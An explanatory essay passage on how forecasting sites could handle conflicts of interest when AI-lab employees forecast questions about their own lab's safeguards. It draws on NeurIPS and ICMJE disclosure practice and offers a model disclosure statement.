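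Waivers would suit questions about labs if the site published each waiver. An expert who once wrote a paper with someone at Lab X is probably a better judge of its safeguards than a stranger who doesn't understand them. That isn't true of a close friend of the engineer whose safeguard failed, and neither conference's software can detect such a friendship unless someone declares it.

Anonymity lets people be candid but makes such ties harder to spot. NeurIPS hides reviewers' names from authors and the public, so a junior researcher can criticise a powerful lab's paper, but the organisers know who everyone is and check for conflicts. People can also declare a sensitive conflict to the organisers alone, which an employee who had privately reported a colleague would need to do. On Polymarket, a trader can be candid without anybody checking for conflicts.

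A forecasting site could verify employers privately and show only a label, such as "works at Lab X", beside a pseudonym. The label would help readers weigh the forecast, but it would also make leaks worse, because a bet on Yes reveals far more when observers know an insider placed it. A more informative disclosure would increase both effects. Labels therefore suit employees whose lab lets them forecast publicly, but they don't make forecasting safe for other employees.

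### What a useful disclosure would state

"I work in AI" is too vague to help, and a bare employer's name leaves out most of what a reader needs. An employee commenting on the Lab X question could write something like this:

> I am an engineer on the Lab X team that builds the safeguards this question covers. I own more than $1 million in company shares and options, and have no bets on this question. My job gives me routine access to incident reports, which I can't discuss. I don't write or approve the company's public statements.

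A person's employer and role show whether they would be judging their own work or a colleague's. Disclosing the value of their equity as a range is more informative than disclosing only that they hold some, because $5,000 and $5 million create very different incentives. The disclosure should list bets in the same sentence as equity, because someone who bets enough on bad news can profit from it overall even if their equity loses value.

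The statement about access should describe the employee's job, never a particular document. An employee can write "I have routine access to incident reports", which is true all year, but "I have seen the draft report" would reveal that a draft exists. For the same reason, employees should write the statement when they join the site and change it only when their job or holdings change.

A disclosure needs a separate sentence on the person's power over the outcome, because neither the ICMJE form nor the NeurIPS statement covers it directly. Unlike drug trial researchers, who can't decide whether a patient recovers, an officer at Lab X can decide whether the lab reports a breach. Someone with that power should not bet on the question or resolve it, whatever they disclose.

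Journals and conferences also penalise dishonesty. ICMJE treats deliberate omissions from its form as misconduct, and NeurIPS may reject the papers of people who declare false conflicts to influence which reviewers they get. A forecasting site could suspend a user or remove their forecasts from the record, but it would first have to find out where the user works.
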